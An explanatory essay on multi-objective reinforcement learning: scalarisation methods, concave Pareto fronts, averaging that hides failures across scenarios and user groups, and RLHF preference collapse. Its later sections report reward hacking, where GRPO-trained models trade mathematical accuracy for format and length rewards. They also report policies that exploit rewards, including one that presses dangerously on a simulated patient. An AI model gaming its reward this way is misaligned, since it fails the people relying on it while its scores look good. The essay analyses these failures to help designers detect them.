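Many tasks allow only a few sensible policies, so changing a weight may have no effect over a wide range and then suddenly replace one policy with another. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé mapped this in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid world where a submarine looks for treasure. The two objectives are treasure and time, and more valuable treasures lie farther away. The task has ten Pareto-optimal policies, one for each treasure, and the researchers set the treasure values so that some choice of weights leads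 to each policy.

Most of the weight range led to one of the ten policies, and the rest was split among the other nine. The researchers tried 1,000 random weight settings and found about eight of the ten policies on average. When they added a third objective, a penalty for depth, one policy was best for 95% of all possible weights. They then tried every combination in steps of 0.001, about 500,000 settings, and still found only seven of the ten.

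A designer who tries a few weights in such a task will probably see the same behaviour each time and may conclude that the weights hardly matter. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a related treasure game, where 101 evenly spaced settings led to eight of the ten best policies. They expect that better-chosen weights would have produced the other two.

Van Moffaert and colleagues also developed a more efficient search. With two objectives, it trains a policy at each end of the weight range, then another at the midpoint if the first two differ. It keeps splitting only the intervals whose ends produce different policies. It can skip the others because a policy that is best at two settings is also best at every setting between them. The search found all ten policies in fewer than 100 training runs with two objectives, though it needed many more with three. Training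 runs in a small grid world take little compute, unlike those for the Gran Turismo agents.

### Policies that no weights can reach

More searching does not help if the desired policy is never the maximum. Consider a delivery robot with two objectives, speed and distance from people, and three possible policies:

- P = (1, 0) is fast but passes close to people.
- Q = (0, 1) keeps its distance but is slow.
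- R = (0.4, 0.4) does moderately well on both.

None of the three dominates another, and many designers would prefer R. Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on distance. The weighted sums are:

J(P) = w  
J(Q) = 1 − w  
J(R) = 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4

Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, the larger is always at least 0.5, so either P or Q beats R at every setting. Q scores highest when w is below 0.5, and P scores highest when it is above. If a designer moves the weight from 0.49 to 0.51, the robot's score for distance drops from 1 to 0. Trying smaller steps only locates the jump more precisely.

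R would need higher scores to win. At (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest sum for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. If its two scores were equal, each would have to exceed 0.5 for R to win at some w. Tossing a coin to choose between P and Q before each trip also gives (0.5, 0.5) on average. The next section explains why that average is a poor substitute for R.

The general rule is easiest to see on a plot with one objective on each axis and each policy as a point. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last achievable point. Where the front bulges outwards, it is called *convex*, and each point on it is the last one for some slope. Where the front curves inwards, in its *concave* parts, the line passes the points inside the dent before it reaches those at the edges,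 so no weights lead to a point inside it.

The shape of the front depends partly on how the designer measures success. If the designer takes the square root of each total before weighting it, P and Q keep their scores, while R becomes about (0.63, 0.63) and wins with equal weights. Van Moffaert and colleagues changed the shape more directly by raising the values of most treasures in an older version of their game until the whole front was convex. They could do this because the values were invented, but values in a real task may represent something the designer can't change.

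### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation is a well-known alternative that can reach points in a dent. It measures how far a policy falls short of a reference point z, which lists the best result for each objective or something slightly better. The designer weights each shortfall, and the policy's score is the largest of them:

C(π) = maxₖ wₖ |zₖ − vₖ(π)|

Lower scores are better. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts, so a policy cannot make up for a very poor result on one objective with an excellent result on another.

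For the delivery robot, the best results are 1 for speed and 1 for distance, so z = (1, 1). With equal weights, P has shortfalls of 0 and 1, which become 0 and 0.5, so its score is 0.5. Q also scores 0.5. R has a shortfall of 0.6 on each objective, which gives a score of 0.3, so R wins. It remains the best policy for every w between 0.375 and 0.625.

| Weight on speed | Highest weighted sum | Lowest Chebyshev score |
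|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Q (0.70) | Q (0.30) |
| 0.49 | Q (0.51) | R (0.31) |
| 0.51 | P (0.51) | R (0.31) |
| 0.70 | P (0.70) | P (0.30) |

One drawback of the method is that it needs a reference point, z, based on the best possible result for each objective. That result is often unknown, so the algorithm may have to use the best result so far plus a margin. The choice of z can affect which policy a given weight produces. In the robot example, moving z from (1, 1) to (2, 2) narrows the range of weights that lead to R to between 0.44 and 0.56.

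Scale also remains a problem, because multiplying a reward by 20 multiplies its shortfall by 20. Since only the largest shortfall counts, the score can stay the same when one reward improves and the others don't change. With equal weights and z = (1, 1), the results (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) both score 0.3.

The more serious problem for reinforcement learning is that the Chebyshev scores of single steps, unlike weighted sums, do not add up to the score of the whole run. Hayes and colleagues point out that in many reinforcement learning frameworks this makes it mathematically impossible to combine the rewards beforehand. The best next action may also depend on what has happened so far. A robot that has made good time should use the rest of the trip to keep its distance, whereas one that is running late may need to hurry. Ordinary algorithms use only future rewards from the current state, so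 they cannot account for this difference unless the state includes the reward totals so far.

A common workaround keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each objective and applies the Chebyshev formula to these estimates whenever the agent chooses an action. This method is not guaranteed to find a Pareto-optimal policy. Van Moffaert and colleagues tested it in their two-objective treasure game, where the weighted sum had divided the weight range into clear intervals with one policy each. Under the Chebyshev rule, the weights that led to most policies were scattered across the range in small fragments, and the same weights could lead to different policies on different runs. The method found about seven of the ten policies on average, even though the Pareto front had no concave regions.

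### A direct comparison

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared the weighted sum with the Chebyshev rule in a treasure game with an entirely concave front. They trained a simple learning algorithm under each rule, using 11 weight settings in steps of 0.1. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns many trade-offs in a single run. Each run lasted 400,000 steps, and they averaged the results over ten trials.

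The table includes *hypervolume*, a standard measure of a set of solutions. With two objectives, it is the area between the solutions and a fixed point that is worse than all of them.

| Method | Optimal solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| The true front | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the two ends of the front, which were taking a small treasure after a single step and making the long trip to the most valuable one. The geometry predicts this result, and neither finer steps nor longer training would have added a third solution. These two solutions still reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, so that figure alone would not have shown that eight of the ten trade-offs were missing.

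The Chebyshev result is harder to explain, since the rule can in principle reach points in a dent. Shah and Jeewa suspect that both rules are biased towards certain regions, and they saw both find solutions during training and later lose them. The missing guarantee may be part of the reason, and 11 settings could produce at most 11 solutions.

The ranking reversed in a second environment, where the agent moved through four rooms and collected three kinds of object, each with its own reward. Across 64 weight settings, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.4 and the Chebyshev rule reached 49. They found 14 and 11 solutions respectively according to the paper's text, but 12 and 9 according to its summary table. On either count, most of the settings led to a solution that another setting had already found, or to none at all. Nobody knows the true front, and Pareto Q-learning could not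 handle the environment's many states, so there is no way to tell how many solutions both rules missed.

The two small grid worlds show that the better rule depends on the shape of the front, which designers of real systems seldom know. Two such examples are not enough to show which rule is better in general.

### When users can change the weights

Some newer systems take the weights as an input, so users can adjust the trade-off after training. For this to work, raising the weight on an objective should improve the result for that objective. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated city where a policy distributes resources such as water and labour among competing needs. It varies one objective's weight at a time and checks whether that objective's result rises with it. The *ordering score* is the rank correlation between the weight and the result, rescaled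 to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means that they are unrelated.

The team trained its own policies with a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule, which works better than a weighted sum on concave fronts but still did poorly on fronts that were both concave and disconnected. Rewards with a threshold also caused trouble. In one problem, an objective earned nothing until production passed five units, and policies often used up resources producing too little to earn any reward.

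On the three largest problems, with 100 resources and 100 needs, ordering scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, depending on the problem and the type of neural network. The networks that found the best sets of trade-offs followed the weights least closely. On one of these problems, replacing a standard network with one designed for graphs raised the hypervolume from 7.9 million to 33.7 million, while the ordering score fell from 0.82 to 0.54.

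## How an average hides a failure in particular scenarios

Because the total J is an average, good results can make up for bad ones in four ways:

- across objectives, as when punctual deliveries make up for passing too close to people
- across scenarios, as when many trips through quiet corridors outweigh a few through crowded ones
- across repeated runs, as when a policy does well on one trip and badly on the next in the same corridor
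- across people, as when a reward learned from many people's judgements suits most of them but not the rest

### How much a failure can cost

Suppose every run takes place in exactly one scenario. Let p(c) be the share of runs in scenario c, and let vₖ(c) be the policy's expected reward on objective k in that scenario. The total is then:

J = Σₖ wₖ Σ_c p(c) vₖ(c)

If each reward runs from 0 to 1, total failure on objective k in scenario c lowers J by at most wₖp(c), the objective's weight times the scenario's share of runs. With a weight of 0.3 and a scenario that makes up 1% of runs, the limit is 0.003, as in the first section's example. This limit doesn't depend on how much harm the failure does, unless the designer has accounted for that harm in the weight or the reward.

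The same reasoning shows how high J must be to rule a failure out. Suppose the weights add up to 1, so a perfect policy scores 1. A policy that scores 1 − δ has lost δ in total, so it cannot have lost more than δ on one objective in one scenario. This gives:

vₖ(c) ≥ 1 − δ / (wₖp(c))

For an objective with a weight of 0.5 and a scenario that makes up 5% of runs, J must be at least 0.9975 to guarantee success in 90% of those runs. When J is 0.97, the formula gives a lower limit of −0.2, which guarantees nothing because rewards cannot fall below 0.

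The frequency p(c) works like a second weight. Raising it makes every objective in scenario c count more, whereas raising wₖ makes one objective count more across all scenarios. Designers choose wₖ deliberately, but p(c) may depend on which building layouts or prompts they happened to collect for training.

### A delivery robot in crowded corridors

A hypothetical delivery robot scores 1 for punctuality if it arrives on time and 1 for distance if it never passes too close to anyone. Five percent of its runs go through crowded corridors. Policy A drives at the same speed everywhere, while policy B waits for people to pass.

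| Policy and objective | Quiet runs (95%) | Crowded runs (5%) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on time | 98% | 98% | 98.0% |
| A, keeps its distance | 100% | 20% | 96.0% |
| B, on time | 98% | 10% | 93.6% |
| B, keeps its distance | 100% | 100% | 100.0% |

A's distance score is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.96, and B's punctuality score is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936. The return vectors are therefore (0.98, 0.96) for A and (0.936, 1.00) for B. With equal weights, A scores higher than B, 0.970 to 0.968.

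Over 1,000 trips, policy A is late 20 times and passes too close to people 40 times. Policy B is late 64 times and never passes too close. If both kinds of failure are weighted equally, A ranks higher, with 60 failures to B's 64. But if keeping a distance from people is a critical preference, A is unacceptable.

B wins when the weight on distance is above about 0.524. At that weight, the 0.04 that B gains on distance balances the 0.044 it loses on punctuality. This threshold depends heavily on the common scenario. If B's caution also slowed it slightly in quiet corridors, so that it was on time in 97% of those runs instead of 98%, the threshold would rise to about 0.572.

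In practice, a weight just above 0.524 would not reliably produce B, because the gap of 0.002 between the two totals is much smaller than ordinary training noise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study of systems that write and revise rewards automatically, ran most versions of one system three to five times with different random seeds. The 95% intervals for differences in task success typically extended about 0.1 either way. Those intervals overstate the noise from training alone, because they also include variation in the rewards that the systems wrote. Even so, the process-diagram study described earlier found a difference of nearly 0.06 between two programs that computed the same reward.

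Averaging over scenarios makes the failure hard to see, because a 20% success rate in crowded corridors becomes an overall score of 0.96. Averaging over objectives also lets punctuality compensate for the failure. A and B have the same results in quiet corridors, so they differ only in crowded ones, where A scores (0.98, 0.20) and B scores (0.10, 1.00). With equal weights, A would still win by 0.59 to 0.55 if every run were crowded. A designer who reported each scenario separately would therefore notice the 20%, but would still get policy A by keeping the equal weights.

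Ranking policies by their worst result also puts A first, because its lowest figure in the table is 20% and B's is 10%. B is the right choice only because distance, unlike punctuality, must hold in every scenario. Any rule that treats the two objectives alike cannot reflect this difference, which is the reason for the per-scenario limits described in a later section.

The overall score can also become outdated when the robot moves to a different building. If 30% of runs there were crowded, A's distance score would fall from 0.96 to 0.76 even though A behaved the same way.

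### Averages over repeated runs

Even within one scenario, an average can describe a result that never occurs. In the earlier three-policy example, policy P scores (1, 0) for speed and distance from people, Q scores (0, 1), and the compromise R scores (0.4, 0.4). Choosing between P and Q by coin toss before each trip gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than R on both objectives. Yet on every trip the robot fails completely on one objective, either passing close to people or arriving late.

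Whether this matters depends on when the designer takes the average. Let G be the reward profile of one run, and let u be a *utility function*, a formula that turns a list of rewards into a single number for how satisfied the user is. There are two criteria:

- *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) averages the profiles first and then applies the utility function: u(E[G]).
- *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) applies the utility function to each run and then averages the results: E[u(G)].

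Suppose the user's utility is the smaller of the two rewards, and R earns (0.4, 0.4) on every run.

| Policy | Profile of each run | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between P and Q | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| R | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin toss wins under SER and R wins under ESR. For a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, because averaging before or after weighting gives the same result. With equal weights, the coin toss scores 0.5 and R scores 0.4 under both. Therefore, no choice of weights can express a preference for each run to be balanced.

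Hayes and colleagues recommend SER when the user benefits from the average of many runs, and ESR when each run matters by itself. They give the example of a commuter whose flexible employer lets early days make up for late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter needs a plan that works each day. Suppose a car takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 80 minutes on the tenth, while a train always takes 30. The car is faster on average, at 26 minutes, but anyone who must arrive within 35 minutes every day should take the train.

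Medical treatment is the usual example for ESR. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) point out in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* that each patient cares about their own balance of cure and side effects, regardless of the average over all patients. Hayes and colleagues add that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. They also rule out any reservoir policy that might open the gates and release all the water onto the town below, however good its other results.

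The criteria for judging a robot may depend on whose interests are at stake. A company that runs thousands of deliveries may care mainly about average performance, but a person in the corridor is affected by how the robot passes them on each occasion.

However, ESR does not solve the problem of the crowded corridors. When the utility is the smaller reward, a run counts only if the robot is both on time and far enough from people. A achieves this in about 94.0% of all runs and B in 93.6%, because B is late on most crowded trips and those trips are only 5% of the total.

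Hayes and colleagues report that most multi-objective research uses SER and that ESR has received little study. Both criteria are harder to use than a weighted sum when the utility function is not linear. Under SER, good runs can offset bad ones, so the best action on one run depends on how the policy performs on all the others. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning ignore this dependence, so they can miss the best policy when chance affects what happens next, as Ding and colleagues explain. These algorithms also tend to average an action's outcomes before applying the utility function. If an action led equally often to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the algorithm would learn (0.5, 0.5), which the action never produces.

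Small errors can also cause large losses. Ding and colleagues describe a user who wants the second of two totals to be as high as possible, with a penalty of 100 unless the first total exceeds a threshold. The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, but its figures only make sense with 8.8. One action has totals of (10, 5) and another has (8.5, 6), so their true utilities are 5 and −94. If the algorithm overestimates the second action's first total by 0.5, it values that action at 6 and chooses it. The error of 0.5 then lowers the user's true utility by 99. With a weighted sum, a small error in the estimated total can cause only a small loss in the true total.

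That is an advantage of weighted sums, but it applies only to the total. In a crowded corridor, the totals of policies A and B differ by 0.04 at equal weights, while their success rates on distance are 20% and 100%, so an error that hardly affects J can still determine whether the robot keeps its distance.

### Averages over people

People who share a system often want different trade-offs. If each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the objectives, with their own weights, maximising average satisfaction is the same as using the average of everyone's weights. The resulting policy is best for someone with exactly those average weights, but other people may do better under a different policy.

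The reservoir from the previous section, where the best trade-offs lie on a quarter circle, shows how uneven the losses can be. Suppose 80% of people give power a weight of 0.8 and irrigation 0.2, and the other 20% have the opposite weights. The average weights are 0.68 and 0.32, and the best policy for them scores about 0.90 on power and 0.43 on irrigation. The majority gets 98% of the satisfaction it would get from its own ideal policy, but the minority gets only 63%.

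Training for one set of weights may also make it harder to serve other users later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares two ways of building a system that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The developer can penalise one type of error more heavily in training, or train for accurate probabilities and let each user choose the threshold for acting on them. Developers usually also apply techniques that discourage extreme predictions. Combined with weighted errors, these techniques can push the predictions for two different cases so close together that no later threshold separates them.

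Gans makes a theoretical argument that tuning a language model to one fixed weighting has a similar drawback when users' aims differ or may change. The main result on prediction holds only if building in preferences makes extra information less valuable during training, which is not true for every choice of weights. Users must also be able to apply their own thresholds well. If that is too demanding for them, building in the preferences can be better.

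Language models often learn from people's preferences without anyone writing weights for different groups. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn a high score from the reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model averages over groups even though nobody asked it to. If η(u) is group u's share of the feedback and pᵤ is the probability that someone in the group prefers the first answer, the reward model learns:

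p = Σᵤ η(u) pᵤ

The group's share therefore acts as its weight. If 80% of people always prefer a direct answer and 20% always prefer a cautious one, the reward model learns that the direct answer is preferred with a probability of 0.8. That is accurate for the population, but the next stage of training can produce a policy that gives the direct answer almost every time.

In the usual model of such choices, the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, here ln 4. Training maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the direct one with odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. It gives the direct answer 80% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the odds are about a million to one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey,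 calls this concentration on a few highly rewarded answers *preference collapse*. One remedy it describes is to limit how strongly the model optimises the reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured how averaging affects reward models by varying the sizes of two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the users. The table gives the share of choices that the reward model predicted correctly. The last column, calculated from the others, is the accuracy for the whole population.

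| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

The population average is almost the same at ten to one as at one to one, although accuracy for the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.420, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. Most of the fall happens by two to one, so a group does not have to be tiny to lose its influence. Chakraborty and colleagues report a lower "total" of 0.568 at ten to one because they weight both groups equally, which makes the problem easier to see.

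The team also proved that, under certain assumptions, a single reward leaves a gap between what a group gets and what it would get from a model trained only for that group. The minimum gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the feedback shrinks. The team calls this an impossibility result, but the theorem does not show that the gap is large in any particular system.

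Their alternative sorts users into groups, learns a reward for each, and at every training step improves the result for the group that is doing worst. They compared the trained models with the starting model, with GPT-4 again judging by each group's preferences. With a single reward and a majority-to-minority ratio of ten to one, the trained model won 45% to 46% of comparisons for the minority across three pairs of groups, so training had made it no better for them and perhaps slightly worse. The alternative won 56% to 60% for the same minority groups without lowering the majority's results. The test had only 50 instructions, so differences of a few points could be chance, and simulated users may disagree more neatly than real ones.

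A policy can neglect a minority even when it could satisfy both them and the majority. In a smaller experiment by the same team, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while 20% wanted short ones and didn't care about tone. A review can be both short and positive, but training with the single reward produced positive reviews that were too long, while the alternative produced short, positive ones. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) makes the same point about deciding whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. Maximising the average benefit can leave some groups below an acceptable minimum even when the budget is large enough to bring every group up to it, and giving those groups more weight can correct this.

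Later work shows that these remedies depend on having enough data about the minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) repeated the film-review task with smaller minorities. As the minority's share fell from 20% to 1%, the minority's score under the MaxMin method dropped by about 12%. A new method that learns features common to all groups limited the drop to less than 6%. On mathematics problems, though, it gave the minority a better average score in only three of five settings.

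*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found that a standard model agreed with people's judgements 46.9% of the time overall, but 56.2% of the time for the majority, the best-served group, and just over 40% for two minorities. Separating the groups in training raised agreement to 68.8% and 73.1% for the minorities and by 7.3 percentage points for the majority. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed from 15.9 points to 9.6. These figures imply that the majority, at about 63.5%, became the worst-served group despite its gain.

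There is similar evidence from reward models outside these controlled experiments. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models poorly matched the views of several demographic groups on controversial topics. Prompting for a particular group's perspective did not fully correct the mismatch.

An average can also suit fewer people than each separate majority suggests. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a 60% majority for direct answers and notes that a user in the minority may also be in the minority on formality, detail and style. If a model follows a 60% majority on three unrelated questions, only about 22% of people get what they want on all three. Counting choices also leaves out how strongly people feel. *MixDPO* (2026) observes that even methods designed for varied preferences generally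 assume that everyone holds them equally strongly, so a majority's mild preference can override a minority's strong one.

Averaging over people helps when they want the same thing and differ only because some of them misread an answer, since it removes their mistakes. It causes harm when they want different things, and the pooled score alone does not show which is the case.

### Averaged away or never measured

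Even a designer who checks every reward separately will miss some failures, because no reward measures them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that even methods that preserve differences between groups cannot recover options that nobody asked people about. More can be missed with robots, because their instructions usually specify what to achieve but omit much of how to achieve it.

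*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives examples of both problems. Researchers from the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and the Anthropic Fellows Program built a benchmark called BIRD to compare systems in which a language model designs the reward, like the one for Gran Turismo. They tested six published systems and two of their own on 21 simulated robot tasks. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients.

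Two of the researchers then watched 257 video clips of trained policies. They rated whether each robot had completed its task and, for most clips, whether it had done so in the way they expected, which the paper calls naturalness. The table compares their completion ratings with the software's scores for the same clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that people and software put the clips in the same order.

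| Set of tasks | Clips | Average software score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moving objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| All clips | 257 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

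The raters were much more generous than the software on Assistax and much harsher on HumanoidBench. These differences cancelled out in the overall averages, 0.47 and 0.46, making it look as though software and people agreed almost perfectly.

The humanoid robots often earned high rewards without walking or crawling as a person would. Nine of the 67 policies reached more than 75% of the reference reward, the hand-written reward supplied with the task, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the training process was not the only cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned rewards comparable to those of the trained policies.

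In the most alarming case, a robot arm in Assistax had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of a 300-kilogram object. The researchers say this is enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward for the patient's preferences.

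In the humanoid results, the reward omits an objective. The reference reward for walking multiplies scores for upright posture, forward speed and low effort, but none of these measures whether the robot walks like a person. Changing their relative importance would not add that requirement. The failure is also not specific to weighted sums, since this reward is a product.

The scratching policy is harder to classify. The Assistax reference reward includes terms for contact force, distance to the target, orientation, speed and effort, so good results on other terms or at other moments may have outweighed the force penalty. A run lasts 1,000 steps, so a brief spike can easily have little effect on the total. The benchmark's measure for Assistax is the share of steps in which the tool is on target and the force meets a set condition, and a single step of excessive force lowers it by only 0.001.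 The paper does not report how long the spike lasted or how heavily the reference reward penalises force, so it is impossible to say how much of the failure is due to averaging.

An omission probably contributed as well. The reference reward was used only for evaluation, and the policy trained on a reward written by a language model. The paper does not print that reward, and it may not have penalised force at all. None of the systems used the separate reward for patient preferences to choose between policies.

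The human ratings are limited evidence. Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the purpose of the study, though they did not know which system had produced each clip. They agreed fairly well on completion, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, at 0.54. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, and the 95% interval for the Assistax correlation runs from 0 to 0.76. The weak agreement on Assistax may be due as much to the raters as to the software, because contact and force are hard to see on video. Across all the tasks, the raters gave 75 clips high marks for completion and gave 11 of those (15%) low marks for naturalness. The researchers chose the clips to cover a range of scores, so 15% is not an estimate of how often such policies occur.

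The two problems need different remedies. If force was in the score, recording the highest force in each run would have exposed the scratching policy. With the humanoid, every term in a breakdown of the rewards could look satisfactory while the robot hopped backward, so someone had to watch it and notice that a requirement was missing, as with the map that showed high pollution around the school.

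## How training on the sum can push one objective down

During training, the weighted sum determines which answers the algorithm reinforces at each step. A language model can therefore keep improving on the sum while getting worse on one objective, even if every reward in the sum measures something useful.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Many language models now train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and each answer j receives a summed reward Rⱼ. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each answer by comparing it with the rest of its group:

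Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table shows an invented group of four answers to a mathematics problem. The rewards for correctness, format and length are each 0 or 1, and all three have a weight of 1.

| Answer | Profile | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong format, too long | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
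| Incorrect, right format, too long | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Incorrect, right format, short | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | +1.41 |
| Incorrect, wrong format, too long | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −1.41 |

The first answer solves the problem and the second doesn't, but both profiles add up to 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this *profile aliasing* in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. The only correct answer gets no reinforcement, and training favours a short, tidy, wrong one. If correctness had been the only reward, the correct answer would have had an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58.

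Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a trivial difference in length into a full-sized update, even if length has a small weight, when the answers in a group score the same on everything else. Suppose three answers in a group have a sum of 2.00 and the fourth has 2.04 because it is slightly shorter. The fourth then gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get if only correctness counted.

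### Accuracy falls while the sum rises

Yuan and colleagues observed the problem while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that was already good at mathematics, on 10,000 problems. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer was correct. The format reward was 1 if the response was a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where the software cut the response off. Each reward had a weight of 1, so the highest possible sum was 3.

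Between training steps 35 and 40, the average sum rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, a gain about four times as large as the loss in accuracy. This change would have lowered the sum only if accuracy had more than 4.1 times the weight of each other reward.

By then, the most common profile was (0, 1, 1), a wrong answer that met both of the other requirements. Responses became much shorter, even though a 2,800-token response would have received the full length reward. A short response is a safe way to finish before the limit and in the correct format.

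Once such answers dominate, GRPO gets less training signal for accuracy, because a group provides that signal only if it contains both correct and incorrect answers. If each answer has a 25.8% chance of being correct, about 91% of groups of eight contain at least one correct answer. That share falls to about 53% when the chance is 9%, and to less than 8% when it is 1%. Yuan and colleagues call this stage *shortcut lock-in*, and the whole process *aggregation-induced reward hacking*. Each reward can be sound on its own here, and the problem comes from adding them, whereas reward hacking usually means exploiting a flaw in a reward.

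After training, the team tested the model on three sets of mathematics problems: MATH-500, AMC and AIME (the hardest). The team also trained DeepSeekMath-7B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The table gives averages over the three sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
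| Qwen3-4B, fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, before training | 8.49 | 19.93 | 68.51 | 32.31 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, fixed equal weights | 15.87 | 97.80 | 97.80 | 70.49 |

Qwen lost a third of its accuracy. Its score fell from 86.4 to 72.0 on MATH-500 and from 26.0 to 6.8 on AIME. This loss isn't visible in the last column, where training appears to have worked well on both models.

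DeepSeekMath's accuracy nearly doubled with the same rewards and weights. It had little accuracy to lose, and learning to finish its answers and present them properly may have helped. Qwen already solved many problems, and on the harder ones it probably needed long reasoning that could reduce its format and length rewards. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Their other experiments also suggest that the failure depends on the task. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citations. Correctness rose for both models on one dataset. On the other, citation scores rose but correctness fell, from 22.2 to 18.0 for Qwen and from 21.7 to 14.8 for Llama. In one example, the model cited the document that named the right person, but its answer described a government department instead of giving the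 name.

In a third setting, a single reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The three scores were closely correlated, and all of them rose during training with fixed weights. An objective is therefore most at risk when answers can fail it and still earn the other rewards, especially if the policy learns to earn those rewards first.

### The covariance law

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a condition for whether the next training step will raise or lower an objective, based on the *covariance* between that objective's reward and the summed reward. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

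Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt, s(y) the summed reward of that answer, and r(y) its reward on one objective. In an idealised training step, the new policy maximises the expected sum minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. If η is the size of the step, the solution is:

p⁺(y) ∝ p(y) e^(ηs(y))

For small η, e^(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 gives:

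p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η(s(y) − E[s])]

Multiplying both sides by r(y) and adding over all answers gives the change in the objective:

E⁺[r] − E[r] ≈ η(E[rs] − E[r]E[s]) = η Cov(r, s)

Averaged over prompts, this is Lu and Jiang's *local covariance law*. To first order, an objective improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the sum, and gets worse if the covariance is negative. For a weighted sum, the covariance of objective k splits into two parts:

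Cov(rₖ, s) = wₖVar(rₖ) + Σ_{j≠k} wⱼCov(rₖ, rⱼ)

The first part comes from the objective's own weight and is never negative. If the reward is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, its variance is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when half the answers succeed and about 0.01 when 1% do. The objective's own weight therefore has little effect when the model almost always fails on that objective. The second part is negative if answers that do well on this objective tend to do badly on the others, and it can outweigh the first.

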